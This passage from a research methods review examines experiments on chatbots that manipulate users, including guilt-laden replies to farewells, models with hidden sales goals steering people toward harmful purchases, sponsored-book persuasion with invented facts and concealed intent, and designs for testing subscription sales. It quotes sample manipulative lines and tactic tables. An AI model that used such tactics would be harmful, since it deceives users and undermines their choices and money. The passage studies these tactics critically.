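Participants made a decision after each of the ten replies. In the two cases of brand bias, they chose between named alternatives, and in the other eight they accepted or declined a suggestion. In one of the brand bias cases, the chatbot favoured a real Paris hotel that cost more and had lower Google ratings than its rival, and participants could have checked the prices and ratings. The compliance rate is the share of all these decisions in which participants chose what the chatbot favoured.

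The model did not always follow its instructions, so two of the researchers read a random sample of 150 replies without seeing the script. Each found a dark pattern in 45 of the 51 replies that should have contained one, and in 2 of the 99 that should not have.

No group in the experiment used a neutral chatbot as a control. The unprotected group followed 71.7 percent of the manipulative suggestions, but might have followed nearly as many from a chatbot without dark patterns. Most of the suggestions were also harmless, so following them was not necessarily a mistake. The results therefore measure the effect of the warnings, not how much the dark patterns changed people's decisions.

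### Warnings before and during the chat

AI Watchdog is a program that appears beside a conversation as an animated dog. It uses a separate language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to check each reply for dark patterns.

Two groups read a briefing about the five types before they started, and one of them also had to write a manipulative message. Two other groups had no briefing. When the program detected a dark pattern during their chat, the dog barked, and a message named the suspected type and prompted the participant to reconsider. One of these groups could dismiss the message, while the other had to reply to it before continuing.

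| | Followed the chatbot | Flagged the manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Dismissible warning during the chat | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning produced a statistically significant reduction in compliance, of 18 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 8 to 28). Half of the unwarned group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 percent of the group given dismissible warnings.

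Poonsiriwong and colleagues expected the compulsory reply to give the strongest protection, but it did not. Still, the gap of about nine points between the two kinds of live warning could be due to chance, so the result does not show that making people write weakens a warning. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could detect only fairly large effects.

The dismissible warning may also have made people suspicious of the chatbot in general. Participants in that group saw about 13 alerts on average, including about four on replies that had no scripted dark pattern. Someone who sees a warning on nearly half of a chatbot's replies might start to reject good suggestions too. The tasks also included choices after neutral replies, and comparing these across the groups would show whether the warning made people more discerning or only more distrustful.

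### Recognising a tactic and resisting it

Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that recognising a dark pattern and resisting it may be separate outcomes. The dismissible warning changed decisions, but participants who saw it did not flag significantly more of the manipulative replies or report more awareness of dark patterns afterwards.

The flags are weak evidence about awareness. Participants could click a small icon on any reply that seemed manipulative, but 80 percent never flagged a scripted dark pattern. They gained nothing by flagging, and in the groups with live warnings, the warning had already pointed out the problem. Participants' ratings of how present dark patterns had been, on a scale from 1 to 7, are more informative. The average was 3.12 in the group with dismissible warnings and 3.51 in the unwarned group. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.1 points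 lower with warnings to 0.3 points higher, so a large increase in awareness is unlikely.

Results for the five types of dark pattern suggest the same thing. Participants flagged anthropomorphism most often, in 14 percent of cases, yet followed 73.3 percent of the suggestions that came with it. They flagged only 4 percent of the sycophantic replies and followed 77 percent of those suggestions. But the types appeared in different decisions, and some suggestions may have been more attractive than others. A direct test would measure whether people who noticed a particular dark pattern followed its suggestion less often than people who missed it. Too few participants flagged anything to make that comparison in this experiment. However, Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study of shopping assistants in which people who recognised the steering still often chose the promoted product.

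### How often models use dark patterns

How often a chatbot uses a tactic is also separate from how much the tactic affects acceptance. The rise in overall acceptance equals the share of conversations that include the tactic multiplied by the percentage points it adds in those conversations. A tactic that appears in 80 percent of conversations and adds 1 point raises overall acceptance by 0.8 points, while one that appears in 10 percent and adds 20 points raises it by 2 points.

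Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI models, measure only the frequency. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, sent 660 prompts to 14 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released by mid-2024. Three of these models then judged the replies. They found dark patterns in 48 percent of them on average, ranging from 30 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The rates also varied by category:

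| Category | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Sneaking | 79% |
| User retention, such as posing as a friend | 77% |
| Harmful generation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | 35% |
| Brand bias | 29% |
| Sycophancy | 13% |

These rates do not describe ordinary conversations, because Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke dark patterns. "Harmful generation" also includes giving users criminal advice they asked for, which is dangerous but not manipulative. The judges were also somewhat partial, since Gemini found less brand bias in replies from its own model family than the other two judges did.

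Combining *f* from this benchmark with *d* from an experiment can be misleading, because the same label can stand for different behaviour. In DarkBench, sycophancy means being dishonest to reinforce what a user already believes, and sneaking means changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it. The chatbot in the AI Watchdog experiment paid compliments and introduced new topics. The two studies therefore do not show that sycophancy is rare but powerful.

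DarkBench also leaves out two of the tactics most relevant to sales, confirmshaming and nagging. Kran and colleagues suggest that confirmshaming may be common in models built to sell subscriptions. Nagging would be hard to detect with single prompts. *CogManip* (2026) uses longer conversations and newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But GPT-4o simulates the user and judges the results, so this benchmark cannot show how people would respond.

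Simulated users can distort measurements of how often a model uses manipulative cues. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied conversations about public policy with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025. They counted the replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. The model produced these cues more often with simulated users than with real participants.

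#### Replies to people who say goodbye

The best figures for commercial products come from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). The study covered six companion apps, which offer users a chatbot as a friend or partner. GPT-4o held 200 short conversations with each app's chatbot and sent a farewell at the end of each one. Two of the researchers classified the replies to the farewells.

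PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59 percent of the farewells, Talkie to 57 percent, Replika to 31 percent, Character.ai to 26.5 percent and Chai to 13.5 percent. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did. De Freitas and colleagues report an average of 37 percent, which excludes Flourish. The average across all 1,200 farewells is 31 percent.

Such replies can only affect people who say goodbye. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, De Freitas and colleagues found that between 11.5 and 23.2 percent included a farewell. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so the tactic would mainly reach the most engaged users.

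### Keeping people in a conversation

A companion app that answers a farewell with a plea to stay resembles a company that tries to talk a customer out of cancelling. To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned 1,161 people to six versions of Jessie, a chatbot they built on OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. After a 15-minute chat, participants chose one of three farewells. Jessie replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative messages taken from the companion apps. Participants could then end the conversation with a clearly visible button and one confirmation, or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

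This design is close to that of the subscription experiments because it has a neutral control and the groups differ only in the first reply after the farewell. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of the exchanges and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (midpoint 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
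| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

All five messages kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues say that manipulative farewells increased engagement "by up to 14×", but their figures for messages give a ratio of almost 16. Both ratios are high mainly because people in the control group sent hardly any further messages. The promise of "one more thing" produced about 3.4 extra messages and kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

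Further messages are also weak evidence that people wanted to stay. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which participants wrote again after a manipulative reply. About three quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43 percent replied politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot. Yet someone who writes "I really have to go" twice counts as more engaged than someone who leaves at once. In the terms used for cancellations, these messages fall between the first attempt to leave and its completion.

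The button worked for everybody, so the software did not obstruct anyone. People stayed because they were curious, angry or reluctant to be rude. Curiosity best explains the effect of the "one more thing" message, which again raised curiosity but not enjoyment in a second experiment with 1,160 people. The effect was about the same after five minutes of chatting as after 15, so it did not depend on a long acquaintance.

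The first manipulative reply was identical for everyone in a group, but the model wrote the rest of the conversation. In one case, the chatbot made further emotional pleas. The results therefore combine the effect of that one-sentence reply with the effect of whatever followed.

The most effective message, the "one more thing" exchange, also caused the least resentment. People who read it were no more inclined to quit the app than those who read the neutral exchange, whereas the clinging and coercive messages made people much more inclined to quit. Luguri and Strahilevitz similarly found that mild pressure raised acceptance without annoying people. The comparison with the neutral exchange may be too favourable to the tactic, though, because the neutral reply in this later experiment was a rather curt "Okay. That's all for now." A warmer goodbye might have produced a lower intention to quit.

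More importantly, the participants only imagined using the app. None of them had a subscription to cancel, and nobody tracked whether the people who chatted with Jessie came back.

### A hidden goal and a list of tactics

A company could also give its chatbot a goal and leave the choice of tactics to the model. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, compared three versions of GPT-4o with 233 participants:

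- a neutral version with instructions to serve the user's interests;
- a version with a hidden goal, which earned 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one;
- a version with the same hidden goal and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

Half of the scenarios in the experiment were about buying a product, such as a fitness tracker, and half were about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each participant dealt with three scenarios of one kind. They rated four options, discussed them with the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. In the purchase scenarios, one option suited the imaginary customer. The others were a product that probably did not exist, one that was too expensive, and one with a low initial price but subscription fees that would eventually exceed the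 customer's budget.

| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

For purchases, the hidden goal raised the rate of harmful switches by about 33 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives different rates, 62.3 percent with the hidden goal and 35.8 percent with the neutral version, a difference of 26.5 points. Both differences are large, but anyone who uses the study should report the discrepancy. The rates also combine all the harmful options, so they do not show how many people chose the subscription.

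The neutral version had instructions to help, and nearly a third of purchase decisions moved to the best option after a conversation with it. The gap between the groups therefore includes both the harm done by the manipulative versions and the benefit of good advice. A chatbot that only stated the facts would be closer to the neutral control in a subscription experiment, which is a plain screen with two buttons.

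Participants rarely suspected the chatbot. In the purchase scenarios, 87 percent found the version with only a hidden goal helpful, and 13 percent mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked. When the chatbot also had a list of strategies, 29 percent mentioned such signs.

The list did not make the chatbot more successful, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough. But the version without the list could also manipulate, since it was instructed to consider the user's vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy and had information about the user's personality. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of adding the list, not the effect of manipulation as a whole. It is also imprecise because each group had only about 39 people. For purchases, the list could have raised or lowered the rate of harmful switches by more than ten percentage points without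 being detected. Most of the single tactics in Luguri and Strahilevitz's Study 2 had smaller effects than that.

#### More manipulation without more success

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar comparison with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The topic was a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Two groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. Its instructions were to use manipulative cues in one group and not to deceive or invent facts in the other. The third group read a set of cards instead.

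In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue with instructions to use them, and 8.8 percent did without. Yet both versions had about the same effect on people's beliefs and their willingness to sign a petition. The instructions also made no detectable difference in most other comparisons, but they did strengthen more people's existing views about investments and reverse more people's preferences between supplements.

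This is good evidence that researchers cannot estimate a chatbot's influence by counting its manipulative replies. It does not show that the cues are harmless. A model may persuade some people with evidence and others with fear, so the share persuaded by unfair means could rise while the overall success rate stays the same.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt produced the intended result less often, while those in which it disparaged other people or groups produced it more often. These correlations don't show which tactics work better, because the model may have used fear and guilt mainly when people resisted, just as the most determined participants in Luguri and Strahilevitz's Study 1 saw the most screens. To measure the effect of an appeal to fear, researchers would have to assign it at random, as De Freitas and colleagues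 did with the replies to a farewell.

### Whether people part with money

Neither Sabour and colleagues nor Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked participants to spend anything. Their participants made decisions for an imaginary customer or an imaginary trip, so a bad choice cost them nothing. Akbulut and colleagues came closer to the subscription experiments by letting people give up some of the bonus they expected for taking part:

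- After discussing a policy, participants could donate part of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a group that campaigned for the position they now held.
- After discussing investments, they could put an additional bonus of $1, £1 or ₹180 into the strategy they had chosen, with a chance of doubling or halving it.
- After discussing supplements, they could exchange part of their bonus for a trial of the one they had chosen. A fifth of the bonus bought three days, and the whole bonus bought seven.

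The campaign groups, investments and supplements were all fictitious, but participants were led to believe that their bonus was at stake.

Only the investment conversations detectably affected what people did with their money. People who talked to either version of the model were more likely to invest their bonus than people who read the cards. This may partly reflect confidence, because participants invested in their own final plan, and a conversation may have helped them understand it.

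The supplement trial is the closest thing to a subscription in these studies, and Akbulut and colleagues call it one in their list of outcomes. However, it did not renew, and participants had nothing to cancel. Neither version of the model made people detectably more likely to pay for the trial than the cards did.

The cards also promoted one supplement, presenting three favourable reviews of it and three unfavourable reviews of the other. No group received a balanced description, so that result does not show that chatbots are bad at selling supplements. Akbulut and colleagues note that the cards were unusually persuasive in this part of the study, perhaps because people trusted what they took to be reviews from focus groups. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other topics.

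Participants in India responded differently from those in the United States and the United Kingdom on nearly every measure, so an effect found in one country may not hold in another.

Experiments could also measure other costly outcomes, such as purchases through a shopping assistant, donations in response to a request, or transfers in trust games, in which people decide how much money to hand to a partner who may keep it. For a subscription, the most useful outcome would be a payment followed by a chance to cancel. None of the five main studies here had a chatbot sell a renewing subscription or handle its cancellation. The table compares each study with the parts of the subscription design.

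| Study | Models tested | Neutral control | Pressure levels | Isolated tactics | Money committed | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | GPT-4o (2024) | No, every group met dark patterns | No, only the warnings varied | No, everyone met all five types | No | No |
| Kran and colleagues | 14 models released by mid-2024 | No participants | No | Six categories counted separately, effects not measured | No | No |
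| De Freitas and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023) in the experiments, six companion apps in the audit | Yes, a neutral goodbye | No | Yes, one opening message per group | No | Up to ten minutes after the farewell; quitting only imagined |
| Sabour and colleagues | GPT-4o (2024) | Partly, a chatbot that gave helpful advice | Two, a hidden goal with or without a list of strategies | No | No | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | No, one-sided cards | Two, a hidden goal with or without instructions to manipulate | No, only correlations | Yes, part of a bonus, for fictitious causes and products | No |

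## Which parts of the design carry over to conversation

Researchers can use most parts of a subscription experiment with a chatbot after small changes, because those parts do not depend on buttons. The tactics are harder to carry over, because some consist of words and others of page layout. Pressure levels are the hardest, since a page shows everyone in a group the same screens while a chatbot adjusts to each person. Few experiments have tested the same tactic on a page and in a chat, so researchers mostly have to infer from how a tactic works whether it would be as effective in conversation.

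### Parts that need small changes

A chat experiment can randomly assign the chatbot's *system prompt*, the standing instructions it works under, just as a page experiment randomly assigns the screen a person sees. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) did this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* with 2,012 Americans who read e-books. Each participant picked one book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used a search page, and the others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five recent models and whose instructions differed between groups.

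The "sponsored" books, one in five, were also chosen at random. They were therefore no better than the rest on average, and a person who picked blindly would choose a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. A seller with several subscription plans could likewise choose at random which plan the chatbot promotes.

Acceptance needs a clearer definition in a conversation than on a web page. Someone who says "Sounds good" may want the service or may only have understood the explanation. The simplest solution is to put an "Accept" button outside the conversation and keep both the button and the payment page it leads to identical in every group. The chatbot should not appear on the payment page. If it does, it can talk people out of cancelling the payment, and researchers can no longer see what people do once the pressure stops.

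Salvi and colleagues added a step of this kind by letting participants swap their chosen book for $1. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. They conclude that the persuasive chatbots created "genuine conviction". The result does suggest that, just after the chat, people valued the promoted books about as much as others valued books chosen without persuasion. But most people in every group took the dollar, so few felt strongly about their book. Everyone also had to pick a book, so the swap could not show whether persuasion makes more people buy. To test that, a subscription experiment has to let people leave without subscribing.

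Researchers can handle dropout in almost the same way. Zac and colleagues deleted the records of people who never opened the offer, which was harmless because those people had not yet seen a dark pattern. A chatbot may begin to persuade in its first reply, so researchers should keep everyone who receives that reply in the analysis and count those who leave afterwards as refusing. They also have to decide in advance how long a participant must be silent to count as having left.

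To check awareness, researchers need to ask people both what they agreed to, including the price and the renewal, and whether the chatbot favoured anything. Answers to the second question are hard to interpret without a control group. In the book experiment, 22.3 percent of people who had talked to an openly persuasive chatbot reported some bias. The published figures imply that roughly one in ten people also reported bias when the search page or chatbot only listed the sponsored books first, and these people mostly named the wrong books. Part of the 22.3 percent therefore probably reflects general suspicion.

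Records of later cancellation are as useful when people subscribe through a chatbot as when they subscribe by clicking. If a chatbot also handles cancellations, researchers should assign its instructions separately from those of the sales chatbot, or they cannot tell which of the two kept people subscribed. An experiment that ends the same day can use another step from the book study, in which the researchers explained which books were sponsored and then let everyone choose again between book and cash. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot (roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it) and by 1.2 points in the search group.

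This is a quick test for regret, but the explanation may cause some of the regret by telling people they were manipulated. One group knew from the start that the chatbot would promote certain books, and its share fell by just as much.

### Tactics made of words and tactics made of layout

| Tactic | On a page | In a conversation | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmshaming | A shaming label on the refusal button | A shaming remark after a refusal | Whether the remark appeared |
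| Nagging | The same request comes back | New requests after a clear refusal | Number of requests after the first refusal |
| Obstruction | Extra screens before a refusal counts | Evasive or delaying replies | Turns and seconds from the first refusal to its acknowledgement |
| Hidden information | The price in small grey type | The price left out or mentioned late | The turn in which the price appears, and who raised it |
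| Preselection | An option already selected | The assistant acts unless told not to | Whether silence leads to a charge |
| False hierarchy | A pale refusal button | Refusal mentioned last and briefly | Words spent on each option |

To refuse an offer on a web page that uses confirmshaming, a person has to click a sentence that insults her. The technique carries over easily to chat because it depends on wording, but there she writes her own refusal and the chatbot can only comment on it, for example by asking, "Isn't your family's safety worth £8?"

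The effect of a remark may also depend on who seems to be making it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which person-like systems provoke social and emotional responses that can add to the pressure to comply. A remark that seems to come from someone might therefore sting more than a label, or it might sting less because a machine's disapproval has no consequences. The experiments so far have not shown which effect is larger.

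Nagging is probably the tactic best suited to conversation, because a chatbot can repeat its request in every reply. Unlike a pop-up, however, a language model rewords its request and may add a new argument each time, so researchers who want to measure the effect of repetition alone have to fix the wording.

In conversation, a chatbot can obstruct users by not accepting a refusal. It may ask for a reason, change the subject or promise to come back to the refusal later. Researchers can still compare refusing with accepting, and the burden is unequal if refusing takes six turns and accepting takes one. When timing these exchanges, they should exclude the time the model takes to generate its replies or make it equal for all groups.

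Evasive replies should do more damage at cancellation than at sign-up. Someone signing up can close the window and owe nothing, but a customer who wants to cancel depends on the chatbot to act, and if she gives up, she is billed again. The greater damage is an inference, because none of the chatbot experiments described so far tested cancellation.

A chatbot can also hide information, but unlike with a web page, the user can ask it what the service costs. The chatbot must then give the price, evade the question or lie. The experiment's instructions to the chatbot should specify which, since a chatbot that gives the price when asked is a much milder treatment than one that invents a lower figure.

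Preselection needs a default, and a chatbot that only talks has none because nothing happens until the person agrees. An assistant that can use a stored card or an existing account can set a default, for example by saying "I'll start the yearly plan tonight unless you tell me not to". The closest evidence for this case is the newspaper experiment that varied automatic renewal, in which many readers avoided a default they could see.

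False hierarchy hardly carries over to conversation. Zac and colleagues suspect that their pale "Reject" button worked partly because it looked disabled, and an option offered in words cannot look disabled. A chatbot can mention refusal last and give it half a sentence. It can also favour one product by writing more about it. In the book experiment, persuasive chatbots wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about one of its rivals. But extra words add information and opinions, whereas the pale button left the offer unchanged. Zac and colleagues call false hierarchy a graphical version of confirmshaming, and a verbal version could easily become confirmshaming itself.

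Many chat windows also contain buttons. The chatbot in the book experiment displayed its suggestions in a row that people could swipe through. Such elements can contain the same dark patterns as ordinary web pages, so they should look the same in every group unless the experiment is about layout.

### People who resist receive more pressure

A persuasive chatbot responds to what a person writes, so the amount and kind of pressure it applies depend on how willing the person was to begin with. Someone who hesitates may get several alarming statistics or repeated requests, while someone who agrees at once may get none.

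A hypothetical experiment randomly assigns 1,000 people to a neutral chatbot and 1,000 to a high-pressure one. Before the chat, everyone answers a question about the service. In each group, half sound interested and half sound doubtful. The high-pressure chatbot uses about one tactic with each interested person and about five with each doubtful one.

| | Neutral chatbot | Pressing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
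| Interested people who accept | 150 of 500 (30%) | 175 of 500 (35%), after light pressure |
| Doubtful people who accept | 25 of 500 (5%) | 75 of 500 (15%), after heavy pressure |
| All who accept | 175 of 1,000 (17.5%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |

Pressure raised acceptance by 7.5 percentage points, and heavy pressure tripled it among doubtful people. A researcher who had only the transcripts from the chatbot that applied pressure would see that 35 percent of people accepted after light pressure and 15 percent after heavy pressure, and might wrongly conclude that pressure backfires. Conversely, if a model uses its tactics only on people who are already wavering, the tactics will look more effective than they are.

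In the invented experiment, researchers could compare doubtful people across the two groups because they asked the question before the chat. It would not be safe to sort people by doubts they expressed during the chat, since the pressing chatbot may have caused some of them. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* gives the general rule that researchers should adjust only for characteristics measured before random assignment, unless they can rule out that the treatment affected them. Otherwise the comparison can be biased even in a randomised experiment.

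Psychotherapy researchers have met this problem. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* notes that a psychotherapist responds to the client rather than just "deliver[ing] an intervention". If therapists repeat an interpretation mainly to clients who have not taken it in, frequent interpretation will correlate with poor results even if each interpretation helps. This may be one reason why techniques that practitioners consider obviously important often show no consistent statistical link to success, a puzzle described in *Responsiveness in psychotherapy* (1998).

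Medicine has the same feedback loop. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* gives the example of statins, which change a patient's cholesterol, and the new reading affects the next decision about statins. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* points out that patients also change their own treatment, for instance by stopping a drug because of side effects. Similarly, users can cut short their own exposure to an AI by leaving a tiresome chat.

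Statistical methods exist for such loops, but they rest on strong assumptions. One is *sequential ignorability*, which roughly means that researchers have recorded everything that influenced both the next treatment and the outcome. Another is *positivity*, which means that every kind of person had some chance of receiving each treatment.

Chat seems likely to meet the first assumption, because the model's replies depend only on its instructions and the text of the conversation, and researchers can save both. But they would have to adjust for whole conversations, no two of which are alike, and a summary such as the number of refusals omits much of what influenced the replies. The second assumption fails if the model answers every flat refusal with an appeal to guilt, because researchers then have no comparison group of people who refused flatly but didn't receive the appeal.

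#### What a count of tactics can show

Salvi and colleagues counted eleven persuasive strategies in their transcripts. Participants chose sponsored books more often when the model added more caveats to the rival books, and this association was the strongest of the eleven. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that the associations may not be causal, because the model chose its strategies in response to each conversation. They still conclude that the models' persuasive power comes more from criticizing the alternatives than from praising the sponsored book. The counts cannot support that conclusion, because the models praised sponsored books in almost every persuasive conversation, leaving hardly any without praise for comparison. The association for praise would therefore look much the same whether praise was the most powerful strategy or a useless one.

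Automatic counts add errors. The program that checked replies in the AI Watchdog experiment flagged more than a fifth of those that had no scripted dark pattern, although human readers found almost no dark patterns in those replies.

The safe analysis compares everyone assigned to one set of instructions with everyone assigned to another. It estimates the effect of the instructions as a whole, including the model's tendency to press harder when people resist. A regulator who wants to know what happens when a company deploys such a chatbot needs this estimate. Counts of tactics are still useful for describing the treatment and checking whether the model followed its instructions.

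To measure the effect of a single tactic, researchers have to assign it, for example at fixed points in the chat, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues did. It helps to ask participants for choices after neutral replies too, so that they can't infer from the request that the last reply was manipulative.

A chatbot that must express disappointment in its sixth reply may do so when it makes no sense, and would probably persuade less than one that chooses when to do it. An experiment with fixed tactics could therefore underestimate how persuasive an adaptive chatbot would be. But if the chatbot chooses freely, researchers cannot tell which tactic worked, so a full account needs both kinds of experiment.

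### Three controls for one chatbot

A plain page with two buttons is enough of a control for another page. A manipulative chatbot differs from that page in at least three ways, because it converses, it argues for the offer, and it manipulates. Three controls separate these:

- a static page with the same facts, price and terms;
- a neutral chatbot that answers questions about the offer and recommends nothing;
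- an honest sales chatbot that argues for the offer with true and relevant reasons, names the drawbacks and accepts the first refusal.

Comparing the page with the neutral chatbot measures the effect of conversation, and comparing the neutral chatbot with the honest one measures the effect of fair argument. Only the comparison between the honest and manipulative chatbots isolates the effect of manipulation.

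The book experiment has, or nearly has, the first two controls. People chose a sponsored book in 22.4 percent of cases on the search page and in 26.8 percent with a chatbot that described all books neutrally, though it also listed the sponsored ones first. With a chatbot told to persuade, the share was 61.2 percent. The neutral chatbot's share was 4.4 points higher than the page's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −2 to 10, and the persuasive chatbot's was 34.4 points higher than the neutral one's. Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion matters far more than the format, and the data support this. The format may still have an effect of several points, and the displays differed slightly, since the page showed ten books at a time and the chatbot retrieved five.

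It is less clear how much of the 34.4 points came from manipulation, because no group talked to an honest sales chatbot. A chatbot that gave accurate reasons for choosing a sponsored book would also have raised the figure. Akbulut and colleagues made this comparison on other topics. Their chatbot usually did about as well when told not to deceive as when told to manipulate, which suggests that ordinary advocacy explains a good part of the 34.4 points. But this is only a guess, because they tested no neutral chatbot and their topics, stakes and instructions were different.

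Without the neutral chatbot, a researcher might attribute all compliance to the tactic under test, even though people seem ready to follow chatbots in general. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a trial with 6,474 participants in which up to 79 percent followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one 20-minute conversation.

The neutral chatbot is feasible. In the book experiment, the neutral version used the books' original descriptions, and an analysis found practically no difference between its language for sponsored books and for other books. The honest chatbot is harder to build, because people disagree about where a strong argument becomes unfair, and the model may argue unfairly despite its instructions. The model that Akbulut and colleagues tested sometimes used manipulative cues even when instructed not to deceive. If the control manipulates a little, the experiment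 will underestimate the effect of manipulation, so researchers should check the control's transcripts and report how often it violated its instructions.

If a study can include only one control, the honest chatbot is the best choice for measuring manipulation. Researchers can use it to test a company's defense that its chatbot merely explains the product well.

### Instructed and unprompted manipulation

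A web designer makes the refusal button grey on purpose, but a company's chatbot may manipulate people without the company having decided that it should. The company can tell the model to shame people who refuse, or just tell it to sell subscriptions and leave the method open. Akbulut and colleagues treat prompts written to manipulate and innocent-looking prompts that only state a goal as separate threats.

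Instructed and unprompted manipulation call for different experiments. Instructing the model to manipulate shows what a determined seller could achieve with it. Testing it without that instruction shows what an ordinary seller would get without asking for manipulation, which depends on both how often the model uses unfair tactics and how well they work.

None of the experiments so far tests the unprompted case cleanly. Akbulut and colleagues didn't prescribe methods for one version, but they instructed it not to deceive, which a seller might not do. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, even the version without a list of strategies had instructions to consider the user's vulnerabilities.

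The persuasive chatbot in the book experiment comes closer. Its instructions were to nudge people towards the sponsored books and persuade them to choose one. The models attached caveats and warnings to rival books much more often than to sponsored ones, embellished their descriptions of the sponsored books, and occasionally invented facts. Embellishment and invention are hard to defend as fair persuasion, although the word "nudge" may have prompted some of the uneven use of caveats and warnings.

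In another group, the researchers also instructed the model to hide its intent. Of these participants, 40.7 percent chose a sponsored book, 20 points lower than with open persuasion but still well above the neutral chatbot, and fewer people noticed any bias. The researchers recruited this group about two weeks after the openly persuaded one, so participants were not randomly assigned between the two, but the gap is too large for this to matter much.

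The distinction affects the remedy too. Salvi and colleagues suggest that independent auditors should examine both system prompts and the behaviour of models. An auditor who read only the prompts would catch a company that orders its chatbot to make people feel guilty, but would find nothing wrong with "sell as many subscriptions as you can", even if the model then made people feel guilty anyway. Only testing the model would reveal that, and the company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models, because a new model may respond differently to the same prompt.

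### Why published effect sizes are not forecasts

The size of an effect in a page experiment does not predict the effect of the same tactic in a chatbot, because acceptance rates differ widely between experiments even in the neutral conditions. In those conditions, about 11 percent of people accepted the identity-theft plan in Luguri and Strahilevitz's Study 1, and about 49 percent clicked to accept the investment product in the experiment by Zac and colleagues.

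The experiments used different products, countries and recruitment platforms. They also had different starting points: the Americans had to opt out of a plan with six free months, while the British participants had to opt in and expected to pay at once. The Americans accepted far less often, even though a default normally raises acceptance. This is likely because acceptance was counted at different steps, since the British click only led to a payment page, where the rate in the neutral condition was 8 percent. No one lost money in either experiment.

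Even with a known baseline, the forecast depends on which measure of the effect a researcher carries over. Mild pressure in Study 1 raised acceptance by 14.1 points, multiplied it by about 2.2 and multiplied its odds by about 2.7. Applied to chatbots with different neutral acceptance rates, these three descriptions of one result give very different predictions:

| Neutral acceptance | Adding 14.1 points | Multiplying the rate | Multiplying the odds |
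|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 50% | 64% | 112% | 73% |

One of these is impossible, and nothing in the page experiments shows which of the others is right.

Results from chats do not transfer much better. In the book experiment, participants did not have to pay for the book they chose, so a sponsored book cost them no more than any other. The amount of money at stake also mattered a great deal, as almost everyone in a pilot gave up the book when the researchers offered $2 instead of $1. Akbulut and colleagues found that the same model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and they warn that success in one field is weak evidence of success in another.

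The tactics in the page experiments may keep the same ranking even if the size of their effects changes, and there is some evidence for this. Hidden information had the largest effect both among the texts in Study 2 and among the designs that Bogliacino and colleagues tested, even though the two studies used different products and took place on different continents. Obstruction also had a larger effect than confirmshaming in Study 2 and in the clicks for the investment product, although chance could explain either gap.

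Visual emphasis does not fit the pattern. It was weaker than obstruction in Study 2 and in the cookie studies, but stronger in the investment study of Zac and colleagues. The order of the designs also changed between the two steps of that study, with confirmshaming overtaking obstruction at payment. That reversal rests on 51 payments against 42 and may be due to chance, but it doesn't support a stable order either.

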